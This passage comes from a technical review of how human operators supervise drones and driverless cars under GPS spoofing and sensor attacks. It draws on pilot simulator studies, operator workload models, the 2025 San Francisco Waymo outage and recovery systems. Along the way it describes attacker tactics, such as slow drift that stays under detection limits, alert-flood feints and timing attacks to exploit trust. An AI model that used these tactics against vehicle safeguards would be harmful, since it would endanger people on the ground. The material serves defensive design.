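Noticing a problem was also easier than identifying it. Eight pilots concluded that only the landing system's vertical guidance was false and kept using its horizontal guidance. Eleven could not identify the problem and switched to a different method of approach. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to rely on people to make up for missing security, because pilots learn to handle faults, and these attacks resembled faults but did not produce the usual indications.

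The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. They also flew without a second pilot, on generic controls, and all but four felt that the set-up limited them to some extent. Extra suspicion would help pilots notice an attack sooner, while the other conditions would delay them, so the study can't establish how quickly a normal crew would notice one.

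In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had thirty student pilots fly a simulated Cessna 172 through three satellite spoofing attacks. The first attack led them toward the wrong airport. The second led them toward the wrong runway and displayed a false speed. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off. No alarm sounded, and there was no air traffic controller to help.

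| Experience | Students | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 | 52.3 s |
| Intermediate | 14 | 46.9 s |
| Advanced | 9 | 42.0 s |
| All | 30 | 46.7 s |

The more experienced students responded sooner and ended up in dangerous situations less often. Durieux and colleagues report an extremely strong statistical effect of experience on response time. But they quote a significance threshold of 7.71, when the threshold for comparing 30 people in three groups would be about 3.35, so the order of the averages is more trustworthy than the reported significance.

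All the students at first blamed a failed instrument. They responded to the problem without recognising the attack, and quick responses often addressed the wrong problem. In the third scenario, for instance, some decided that the airspeed indicator had failed and began the wrong procedure. Durieux and colleagues link this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a first guess, and found the bias at every level of experience. A single analyst judged who showed the bias, without a validated measure, and the team treats that part of the study as exploratory.

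The students spent about 71% of their viewing time on a group of displays that included the falsified figures. In the first scenario, a moving map on a second screen still showed the true flight path, because the simulator could not falsify the map. A student who compared the two screens could have found the discrepancy. This made detection easier than in a complete spoofing attack, which would have falsified the map as well.

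Only the Duke experiment included cases without an attack, which makes it the only one of the three that can give a false-positive rate:

| | Duke experiment | Smith and colleagues | Durieux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 people aged 19 to 34 | 30 airline pilots | 30 student pilots |
| Attack | Sudden turn | False alarms or a false landing beam | False speed, distance or heading |
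| Warning | Notification after 10 to 20 s | Alarms in two of three attacks | None |
| Cases without an attack | 47% of notifications | None | None |
| Main measure | Correct decisions | Pilots' actions | Response time and outcome |

### What an "attack" verdict is worth

The false-positive rate becomes crucial when real attacks are rare. Let *h* be the share of real attacks that operators recognise (0.78), *f* the share of false alarms that they take for attacks (0.16), and π the share of notifications that are real. When an operator decides that a drone is under attack, the probability that this is correct is

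π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*).

In the experiment, the share of notifications that were real, π, was 8/15, or about 53%. The formula then gives an 85% chance that the operator is right when judging a notification to be real. If only 1% of notifications were real, an operator with the same skill would be right in only 4.7% of those judgments.

| Notifications that are real | "Attack" verdicts that are right | "No attack" verdicts that are wrong |
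|---|---|---|
| 53% | 85% | 23% |
| 20% | 55% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 3% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

If ten of 1,000 notifications are real attacks, the operator recognises about eight of them and sends home about 158 drones that were flying normally. An "attack" verdict multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.78/0.16, or about 4.9, but the odds start at 1 to 99, so they rise only to about 5 to 99, a probability of 4.7%. For an "attack" verdict to be right half the time, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.8%. A second operator who independently reached the same verdict would raise the probability of an attack to about 19%.

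The planner's worst-case guarantee is unaffected because it assumes an attacker is present, but people may be less willing to use the system if most of the flights it interrupts would be safe. To decide how far to trust an operator's report, a designer needs an estimate of how often notifications are real, in addition to the 78% and 84% from the experiment.

### When attacks are rare

The calculation keeps *h* and *f* fixed as attacks become rarer, but people's behaviour will probably change. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in a simulated baggage-screening task. Those shares are close to the 53% and 1% above.

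Professionals are also more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards among those affected, and notes that the effect is hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks. In an experiment where people each handled 300 emails, attacks were also significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. A better automatic filter can therefore make the person checking what it lets through less reliable, because that person sees fewer attacks.

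The effect of rare attacks on a drone operator depends on why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that they demand more evidence before reporting something they seldom see. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates this threshold from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Suppose operators keep the sensitivity they showed at Duke but raise their threshold until their miss rate quadruples, from 22% to 88%. If the evidence for attacks and for false alarms is normally distributed with equal spread, their false-positive rate falls to about 0.2%. Out of 10,000 notifications with 100 real attacks, they would then recognise 12 attacks instead of 78, but wrongly send home only about 16 drones instead of 1,584. Their "attack" verdicts would be correct about 43% of the time.

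Mind wandering would be worse, because an operator whose attention drifts can miss attacks without becoming more careful about false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Laboratory search tasks differ from comparing a map with a moving picture, so neither the quadrupled miss rate nor its explanation applies directly here. But operators probably also miss more attacks when attacks are rare, so 78% is likely too high for an operator who hardly ever sees a real one.

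### Scheduled checks on unflagged attacks

The planner relies on the location check for attacks that raise no alarm. In the Duke experiment, a notification told the participant which drone to look at and what to suspect. The group deliberately did not test whether people would notice an attack without a notification. A scheduled check falls between these two cases, because the planner asks the operator to look at a particular drone but gives no reason to suspect a problem.

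The attacks also differ in how far they move the drone off course. At five metres per second, the speed assumed in the earlier grid example, a drone that turns 30 to 60 degrees off course is 37 to 65 metres to one side after 15 seconds. Hidden drift of one metre per second moves it only 15 metres in that time and changes its direction of travel by about 11 degrees. An operator may still be able to see that change, as the Duke group cites laboratory work in which people could detect a change of 1.8 degrees, on average, in the direction of moving dots. But an operator who joins partway through sees no sudden turn and may have to judge from a single view of the ground.

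Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the operator's skill and current workload, as well as any effect of repeating a check. Leaving out workload has some support, since doubling the number of drones did not significantly reduce accuracy. Leaving out skill fits the data poorly, because gaming experience had an effect and there were more perfect sessions than expected. None of these studies tested repetition by having the same person judge the same view again.

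Differences in skill also reduce the benefit of repeating a check. Suppose half of all operators succeed 95% of the time and the other half 65%, so that the average is 80%. If each of two checks is assigned to an operator at random, at least one succeeds with probability 0.96, as in the corridor example. If the same operator does both, the probability is only about 0.94, because a failed first check makes it more likely that the operator is one of the weaker ones. If the operator is known to be one of the weaker ones, it is 0.88. A planner designed to give a worst-case guarantee should use 0.88 unless it has information about who is on duty.

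The model also treats a check as instantaneous, so the drone does not move while the operator is thinking. The student pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond in a different task, which suggests the scale of the delay. In that time, a drone flying at five metres per second would cross more than four 50-metre cells, and a hidden drift of one metre per second would carry it almost a full cell sideways. The drone should therefore hover while it waits, if it can do so safely, or the planner should count the operator's response time as extra steps without a check.

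To measure the probability that a check succeeds, which the planner needs, an experiment would have to use gradual attacks, give no hint of which drones are affected, and include many checks in which nothing is wrong. Until someone runs such an experiment, a designer can calculate how much the chance of arriving depends on that probability. In the earlier three-leg flight, five checks gave a 94% chance of arriving when each check succeeded with probability 0.8. If that probability were 0.6 for unflagged attacks, five checks would give a 68% chance, and it would take eight to reach 95%.

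## Deciding when to ask the supervisor and what to show

An operator who is checking one drone's location has less time for the others. Suppose each check takes one minute and the operator can spend a quarter of their time on checks. The operator can then make 15 checks an hour, so if they check six drones in turn, they check each one every 24 minutes. For *n* drones, checks of *c* minutes and a share *s* of the operator's time, the interval between checks of the same drone is *nc*/*s* minutes.

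The plans discussed so far need far more attention than that. If a drone crosses a 50-metre cell every 10 seconds and needs a check every four steps, the operator would have to check it every 40 seconds, more than a full-time operator could manage even for a single drone. With 24 minutes between checks, a hidden drift of one metre per second could take the drone 1,440 metres off course. Inertial sensors that limit the drift to five centimetres per second would cut this to 72 metres. The operator can also spread the checks unevenly. If four drones over open country get one check an hour each, the remaining 11 checks are enough to check two drones near forbidden zones about every 11 minutes each.

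### How long a check can wait

The accuracy that Elfar and colleagues could guarantee fell as the drone waited longer for a check. A longer wait gives the attacker more places to choose from, and one of them may be as hard to check as the forest in the corridor example. It also allows larger errors, which should be easier to see, but the attacker does not have to use the largest one available.

Checking early also interrupts the operator more often, and the drone may have to detour to reach a place where a check is likely to succeed. On the ten-by-ten map, step six was the compromise because it needed a shorter detour than the steps on either side and lost little accuracy. This choice applies only to that map and starting point.

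In Elfar and colleagues' method, the designer limits the number of checks and sees the resulting worst-case chance of arrival and expected mission time, rather than assigning a penalty to each use of the operator's attention. Each drone on their map needs at least five checks, so six drones would need 30. These would take the operator in the example above two hours, which is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. The planner only advises the operator when to check, so the drone also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time.

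### Models of a busy or tired operator

The Duke planner treats every check as if the operator were equally fresh. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) had already shown how a planner could account for the operator's condition. In its example, a drone visits points on a road network while an operator steers its camera. The drone moves on if the picture is good and otherwise circles while the operator tries again.

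The chance of a good picture depends on the operator's workload, fatigue and proficiency. For each picture, workload is equally likely to be low or high. Fatigue sets in after a fixed number of pictures and reduces the chance by a constant factor. More proficient operators start with higher chances. In one set of values, the chance is 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload, and after ten pictures fatigue cuts both by 30%, to 0.63 and 0.56.

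A fresh operator with these values needs 1.18 attempts per good picture on average, and a tired one needs 1.68. Each extra attempt takes 10 units of time, while flying one section of road takes 60, so fatigue adds only about five units per stop. The operator's choice of roads had a larger effect. With an operator who always avoided restricted zones, the plan that used the least fuel for a three-point mission needed eight units. With one who tended to accept the risk, it needed five but crossed a restricted zone. Feng and colleagues also suggest showing operators the trade-off between speed and avoiding restricted zones. In one case, the fastest plan took about 400 units of time and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average, while avoiding them completely took at least 1,040 units.

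Feng and colleagues state that they invented these numbers because they had no data from real operators. The fatigue factor is at least plausible. They cite a study of people watching for infrequent signals, in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and settled at 70–80% of their initial level.

Their model has no attacker. A second version treats the operator as the opposing player in a stochastic game, but only because the operator's choices are hard to predict. The drone's own data are always true, and a failure only causes a delay, because the operator always recognises a bad picture. A failed location check can do much more harm than that if the operator confirms a false position and nobody notices.

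The model also leaves out two effects that matter for scheduling checks. Its fatigue counter never goes down, so a break does not help, and its workload is random, so sending more requests does not make the operator busier. In the game version of the code on PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* page, a tired operator with a high workload gets a good picture every time, apparently because of a typing error.

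A designer could still borrow the fatigue counter for the drone. If operators recognise 78% of attacks when fresh and lose 30% of that accuracy after ten checks, the planner should assume from then on that they recognise 55%. At 15 checks an hour, the operator would reach that point after 40 minutes.

### When a request is worth the interruption

Besides its scheduled checks, a drone can request one because something looks suspicious. Let *p* be the estimated probability of an attack. Suppose a missed attack costs 1,000, a wrong alarm 50 and an interruption 10, in any unit. Using the Duke experiment's rates of 78% for recognising attacks and 16% for false positives, a request saves an average of 1,000 × 0.78*p* and costs 10 + 50 × 0.16(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 2.3%, so the drone should ask only above that level. With *m* for the cost of a missed attack, *w* for a wrong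 alarm, *i* for an interruption, and *h* and *f* for the two rates, the threshold is

(*i* + *fw*) / (*hm* + *fw*).

The threshold depends heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Ask when the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.3% |
| Drone over empty fields, so a missed attack costs 100 | 21% |
| Drone near an airport, so a missed attack costs 10,000 | 0.23% |
| Operator busy, so an interruption costs 40 | 6.1% |
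| Operator slow to report attacks (12% recognised, 0.2% false positives) | 8.4% |

The last row uses the operator from the earlier calculation who seldom sees an attack. Asking this operator is worthwhile less often because they nearly always answer "no attack".

At the threshold in the original example, only about one in ten "attack" verdicts would be right. The drone should still go home after such a verdict, because that prevents an average loss of about 100 and causes an average loss of about 45. This assumes that going home prevents the whole loss, which is too optimistic if the drone is already close to a forbidden zone.

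The cost rule is not enough on its own, because a stealthy attack leaves the sensor data looking normal and the drone's estimate of *p* at its usual level. If that level is below the threshold, the drone never asks. The planner therefore has to schedule checks based on the reachable set, however normal the data look, and use the cost rule only for additional requests.

### Attackers who wait for trust to build

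An attacker may also exploit how people's trust changes over time. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks that fool AI models with altered inputs and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They then simulated a person and an AI system making ten decisions in a row. The person accepts the AI's answer if a reliance score, which rises and falls with the AI's record, is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. Without an attack, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 90%. An attack can fool only the AI.

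An early attack can backfire because it makes the person take over. If an attack always causes an error and the person never goes back to the AI afterwards, Fan and colleagues' formula gives an average error rate of 19% for a single attack on the first decision and 28% for one on the last. In the simulation, two attacks did more damage when they were far apart, because correct answers in between restored some of the person's trust. Additional attacks did not increase the damage and sometimes reduced it.

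This is weak evidence about real supervisors, since no people took part. The timing result also depends on the exact settings. By the paper's formula, one attack lowers the reliance score from 0.80 to 0.70, exactly the threshold, so a slightly different setting would change when the simulated supervisor stops trusting the AI. The simulations that varied the settings are more informative. In them, accurate supervisors who were slow to rely on the AI gave the most protection.

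A long run of successful checks is a poor reason for the drone to wait longer before the next one. Fan and colleagues suggest that vehicles could compare map data with what their cameras see at random times, so that an attacker would find it harder to predict when a false input will go unchecked. A drone planner could do the same within the limits of a safe route. If the latest safe time for a check is step six, the planner could pick step four, five or six at random. The average interval would fall from six steps to five, so the operator would do 20% more checks.

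### Floods of alerts

Extra checks help only if the operator has time for them, and an attacker can try to use up that time. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) studied attackers who set off many alerts with harmless feints to hide a real attack. In one of their examples, repeated failed logins distract the staff of a nuclear plant while the attacker slowly changes the reactor's temperature.

Their model covers operators who inspect alerts as they arrive. A new alert can make the operator abandon the current inspection, and many alerts raise stress until the operator works less efficiently. As a defence, the software makes the next few alerts less noticeable while the operator is busy, for example by muting their sound or showing them in a pale colour. Alerts that the operator does not inspect go into a queue for later.

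The simplest version of the model assumes that the operator drops everything for each new visible alert and cannot see the played-down ones at all. Suppose alerts arrive at random, 10 seconds apart on average, and an inspection takes 20 seconds. If the software hides the next *m* alerts, the operator finishes when no more than *m* arrive in those 20 seconds:

| Alerts hidden per inspection | Chance of finishing | Finished inspections per 100 alerts |
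|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 41% | 20 |
| 2 | 68% | 23 |
| 3 | 86% | 21 |
| 4 | 95% | 19 |

The operator finishes the most inspections when two alerts are hidden. If fewer are hidden, the operator keeps abandoning inspections, and if more are hidden, too many alerts go unexamined. Huang and Zhu's program uses reinforcement learning to find the best number to hide for each type of alert, based on how a particular operator responds. In simulations, it reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. They took typical arrival and inspection times from earlier research, but simulated the operators, so the reduction has not been measured with real people.

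The chance of finishing depends on the arrival rate of alerts multiplied by the inspection time, so halving the inspection time helps as much as halving the number of alerts. A clear display therefore helps defend against feints by making inspections faster.

This method sets how many of the next alerts to play down based on the one the operator is inspecting, before those alerts are known. A feint that takes a long time to inspect could therefore create a quiet period that hides a real attack. Drone software should exempt any request that cannot wait until the operator is free.

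### The San Francisco power cut

Ordinary events can overload supervisors just as badly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo said that its cars wait until a worker answers.

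Other sources agree with this account of the cause but describe more serious consequences than Waymo does. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Both sources report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo's filing puts only 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the larger figure probably counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

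The requests came close together because they had the same cause, and this may have been a bigger problem than their total number. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. If the same number had been on duty in December, and each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a minute of an operator's time, the staff could have handled them all in 100 minutes. Average demand is a poor guide to how many supervisors a fleet needs if one event can make every vehicle request help at once.

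Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote workers deal with each car separately. Waymo has since introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It can also notify the whole fleet of a power cut. Cars at dark signals then don't need to ask for help, its director of product management told the hearing covered in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

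Drone software could combine requests in a similar way. If several drones in one area report suspicious positions, it could ask the operator a single question about interference there and list the drones in order of urgency. Telling the drones not to ask would be much riskier, because a drone with a false position cannot correct it without outside evidence, whereas Waymo's cars can already cross a dark junction without help. An attacker who forged a fleet-wide instruction not to ask would also remove the human check from every drone.

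### What the operator needs to see

For a location check, the most important item on the screen is evidence that does not depend on the suspect sensor. The camera picture qualifies only if the software does not alter it. For example, if a program uses the satellite position to print street names on the video, a false position will affect both the map and the picture, so the two will seem to agree.

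The map should show a drone as a shape covering its reachable set. Most maps, including RESCHU-SA's, show a dot, which presents the reported position as a fact when the purpose of the check is to test it. With a hidden drift of up to one metre per second, the shape would be a circle whose radius grows by a metre every second until the next successful check. The display could also put the camera picture beside map views of the two or three places in the set that are easiest to confuse. The operator would then have to choose between places instead of confirming one, which might reduce the confirmation bias seen in the student pilots. The Duke studies did not test such a display, but its layout would matter, because in their route comparison the people who ran out of time had mostly picked the upper picture.

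The operator also needs to know how long each request can wait. Suppose a forbidden zone lies 150 metres to the side of a drone's planned course, and the drone has gone 60 seconds without a check. If it can drift sideways at one metre per second, it could already be 60 metres off course and could enter the zone in another 90 seconds. If a check takes a minute, the operator has to start within 30 seconds. Sorting requests by this remaining time would let the operator handle the most urgent first, but it would not help if too many became urgent at once for one person to handle.

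Finally, the display should give the reason for the request. The best evidence for this is an exploratory experiment in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018). Pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system than pilots who were not. They also paid less attention to their basic flying instruments and performed worse. A warning about a possible attack seemed to reduce several of these effects. AIN (2020) also reports increased workload and distrust among the airline pilots in Smith and colleagues' simulator study.

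A warning may therefore help an operator stay in control of the rest of the job during an attack. But operators would soon learn to ignore warnings if every scheduled check came with one. Labelling scheduled checks "routine" would be more honest, but it could make operators less careful with the only requests likely to expose a stealthy attack. A better label might give the purpose of the check, such as "confirm position: forbidden zone within reach in 90 seconds". That gives the operator a reason to look closely without suggesting that an attack is likely.

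## Acting when an attack is suspected

When the anomaly detector raises an alarm, or an operator reports that the map and camera disagree, a drone in flight can no longer rely on its estimated position. It must find the false input, stop using it, estimate its position from the remaining sensors and choose a safe manoeuvre. It must also tell the operator and later decide when to trust the input again. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery as restoring a system's physical state to a target condition, such as a car parked on the shoulder of the road. Their survey covers only 30 papers published from 2014 to 2023, and they note that far more research deals with detection.

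### Finding and removing the false input

The estimator combines data from several sensors, so a false reading from one affects its other estimates. The attack on the Hornet Mini worked through false vertical speed, and discarding only the GPS receiver's position would not have stopped it. The drone therefore has to discard everything the receiver produces. It also has to determine when the attack began, because its estimates have relied partly on false data since then.

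*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki et al., 2024) describes DeLorean, a program first released in 2022 that tries to identify which sensors are under attack. After an alarm, it measures how much each estimated quantity, such as position or tilt, changes between readings. The limit for each quantity is its median change in normal flight plus three standard deviations. If two successive changes exceed the limit, DeLorean flags the sensor used to estimate that quantity as attacked. Requiring two large changes filters out brief disturbances.

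On one of the test drones, the position limits were between 3.4 and 5.2 metres. A false position that moves a metre at a time would stay below them, and Dash and colleagues do not explain how a test for large jumps would identify the attacked sensor in that case.

DeLorean disconnects only the sensors it identifies as compromised, whereas the best earlier method disconnected all of them. The team tested both methods on a real drone fed false satellite and accelerometer data. With every sensor disconnected, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 during take-off and later landed 15 metres from its destination. With DeLorean, it stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off and landed at its destination.

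### Estimating position from what remains

DeLorean replaces the missing measurements with a prediction. It records the drone's estimated state in consecutive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current window and takes the last state from the previous one. It uses that state and the commands sent since then to calculate where the drone should be, and combines the result with current readings from the sensors it still treats as reliable.

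Dash and colleagues chose the window length because stealthy attacks on the satellite receiver went undetected for 15 to 18 seconds at most. But an attack can begin near the end of one window and trigger the alarm in the next. For example, if the windows are 15 seconds long, an attack begins at second 28 and the alarm sounds at second 40, DeLorean would start from second 30, when the estimate already contains two seconds of false data. A gradually growing attack corrupted the stored data in one test, although the error was small and the drone still recovered. Going back a full 15 seconds from the alarm would avoid the problem but require a longer prediction.

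The table gives the percentage of simulated missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or stall. PID-Piper, an earlier program from the same group, keeps the vehicle moving with a learned controller.

| Types of sensor attacked | DeLorean | All sensors disconnected | PID-Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
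| 4 | 88% | 82% | 0% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 0% |

In tests on three real drones and a ground rover, every mission succeeded when up to three types of sensor were under attack, and 80% succeeded when all five were. None of these vehicles crashed. However, the team added the false data in software and assumed a path without obstacles.

There is less evidence on false alarms. In simulated flights with wind but no attack, DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in 5% of missions, compared with 15–20% for three simpler methods of diagnosing the sensor. Each figure comes from 20 missions, so DeLorean started one unnecessary recovery and the simpler methods started three or four each. DeLorean's unnecessary recoveries delayed missions by about 1% on average, and those of the simpler methods by more than 10%.

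An attack that only a location check reveals could have begun at any time since the last successful check. If that check was 24 minutes ago, predicting the drone's position from past commands would be nearly useless, because wind and small model errors add up. The drone would need a new position from an outside source. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports two ways to get one. When some drones in a swarm had a trusted absolute position, the others reduced a satellite error of about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres. In a simulation with computer-generated camera images, drones recovered their position with a median error of 7.1 centimetres. Distances between neighbouring drones are not enough on their own, because false signals that shift the whole swarm equally leave those distances unchanged.

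### Why "send it home" can fail

Many drones have a return-to-home function for emergencies. According to *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025), this function depends on satellite navigation, as do the virtual fences that keep drones out of forbidden areas. If the reported position is 100 metres east of the true one, the drone will stop 100 metres west of home. An attacker who keeps adjusting the error can choose where the drone ends up. Landing immediately doesn't require knowing the drone's position, but Dash and colleagues warn that the drone may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker.

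*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) gives a formal test for a recovery manoeuvre. The path must end in a region where the attacker can no longer interfere. It must avoid every state that is unsafe or open to further attack, and every state from which events outside the controller's control could lead to one. A route home through the area where the spoofing began fails this test. Dash and colleagues assumed that a transmitter could affect a drone up to 200 metres away, so a drone directly above it would need 40 seconds at five metres per second to fly out of range. It could navigate by compass and inertial sensors, provided the heading is safe from every position in its reachable set.

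Hovering is often the better first step because it gives the operator time to look. But the drone needs a camera or good inertial sensors to hold its place. Without a usable position estimate, many drones keep their height but drift with the wind.

That happened to a 12.8-kilogram survey drone in Wallsend, England, in December 2019. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how compass interference disabled the drone's automatic modes. The pilot selected return-to-home several times, but it was unavailable. The crew lost sight of the drone after about 10 seconds, and it hit the roof of a house after 75 seconds. The radio link worked throughout, and the drone would have responded to the joysticks, but nobody moved them. Investigators did not establish the source of the interference, so the case is evidence only about how the crew responded.

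Neither the pilot nor the observer had practised emergencies since training in 2018. The controller displayed "GPS-compass error" but no instruction for responding to it. A message such as "return-to-home unavailable: steer manually" would have been more useful. When an attack is suspected, the display should also show the time of the last trusted position and the manoeuvre the drone has begun.

### When nobody answers

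A drone that asks for help needs a time limit for the reply and a safe action to take if none comes. AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60* (2019) describes a 2018 accident in London in which a drone in strong wind offered its pilot the options "Home and Land" and "Ignore". The pilot chose neither, and the drone automatically began returning home. A software error then made it treat its current position as home, so it began to land. It lost its link, hit a tree and broke up. The manufacturer had known of the error for more than a year and had released a correction ten days before the flight, but the operator had not installed it.

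A fallback can also fail because the drone never recorded the data it needs. AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021) describes a police drone that took off before obtaining a satellite position, so it had no recorded home to return to when it lost contact with its controller. It drifted, and searchers found it the next day about five kilometres away. A drone should therefore test its fallback before take-off and have at least one that does not rely on satellite position.

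The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, quoted in the UK Government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a stop. It may begin immediately if the failure is severe. In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at the rule's original limit of 60 kilometres per hour, and would travel 361 metres at the 130 kilometres per hour allowed by an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records. A drone with a false position is closer to the case of severe failure, because the error can grow while the drone waits and keeps using the same input.

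A whole fleet can also lose contact. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. This option depends on a working link, so each drone needs its fallback on board. Fleet operators also need people to collect stranded vehicles. City officials and Waymo agreed at SFCTA's hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to do this.

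### Changing control by degrees

So far the drone has either trusted an input or rejected it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) calls for research on flight control that adjusts a drone's autonomy or mission when it suspects spoofing. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a graded response of this kind for driverless cars. Their system, RAIL, calculates three warning signals from 0 to 1:

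- the difference between the planned curve and the curve the car actually follows
- how soon the car would hit the nearest obstacle
- how unusual the readings are from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light

With *r*ᵢ for each signal and *w*ᵢ for its weight, the risk score is

1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃).

The three signals have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. If the first two signals are both at 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, so RAIL intervenes. A lidar signal of 1 with the others at zero gives exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. According to the paper, one strong anomaly should be sufficient, but with these weights only the collision signal can trigger a response alone. The score reaches only 0.71 when all three signals are at their maximum, so it is not a probability of attack either.

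Once the score passes the threshold, RAIL picks a protective action *ã*, such as limiting speed, braking or restricting steering. It mixes this with the normal command *a* as (1 − α)*a* + α*ã*, where α is the share of control given to protection. If the normal steering command is 0.6, the protective one is 0.2 and α is 0.75, the car steers at 0.3. RAIL updates this 10 times a second, and a person can override it at any time.

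RAIL learns which protective action to use partly from whether a human takeover follows. This measure of success is convenient, but it would rate a bad action as successful if an inattentive supervisor never took over.

The team tested two attacks in a driving simulator, each in five-second bursts every 30 seconds. The first changed steering or acceleration commands by up to half their full range, to imitate false messages on the car's internal network. The second added a phantom obstacle to the lidar data, four metres ahead of the car. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, while HACO and HAIM learn from human takeovers. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which introduced HAIM, a human expert decides when to intervene during training.

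| Attack and method | Reached the goal | Human takeover | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| False messages: PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| False messages: HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False messages: HAIM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| False messages: RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| False lidar: PPO | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| False lidar: HACO | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| False lidar: HAIM | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
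| False lidar: RAIL | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Without an attack, RAIL and HAIM both reached the goal in 85% of runs. Under attack, RAIL reached the goal only slightly more often than HAIM, but attacks succeeded about half as often against it. The two rates are hard to reconcile, because a run counts as reaching the goal only if the vehicle doesn't collide or leave the road, and an attack counts as successful only if the vehicle does one of these. The rates should therefore not add up to more than 1, but for HACO under false messages they add up to 1.33. Wasif and colleagues may have counted the two over different sets of events.

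The false messages also enter before RAIL's protective layer, so the layer can correct them. An attacker on a real internal network might alter commands after they leave that layer, and RAIL could then respond only to the car's movement.

The takeover figures do not measure how people respond. Wasif and colleagues describe no human participants and do not say whether a person or a program took over. They leave further study of workload and of how well people understand the system to later work.

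### Acting at once or waiting for confirmation

The wait for a person to answer can be the largest part of the response time. The drone in the earlier example drifts sideways at one metre per second toward a forbidden zone 150 metres away. Suppose the detector takes 15 seconds to raise the alarm and the operator then takes 47 seconds to answer, about the average for the student pilots. Once the drone stops using its satellite receiver, it can hover using its camera and drift no more than five centimetres per second.

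| Time since the attack began | Drone hovers at the alarm | Drone flies on until the operator answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s: alarm | Up to 15 m off course | Up to 15 m off course |
| 62 s: operator answers | Up to 17 m | Up to 62 m |
| 150 s: if nobody has answered | Up to 22 m | Up to 150 m, at the forbidden zone |

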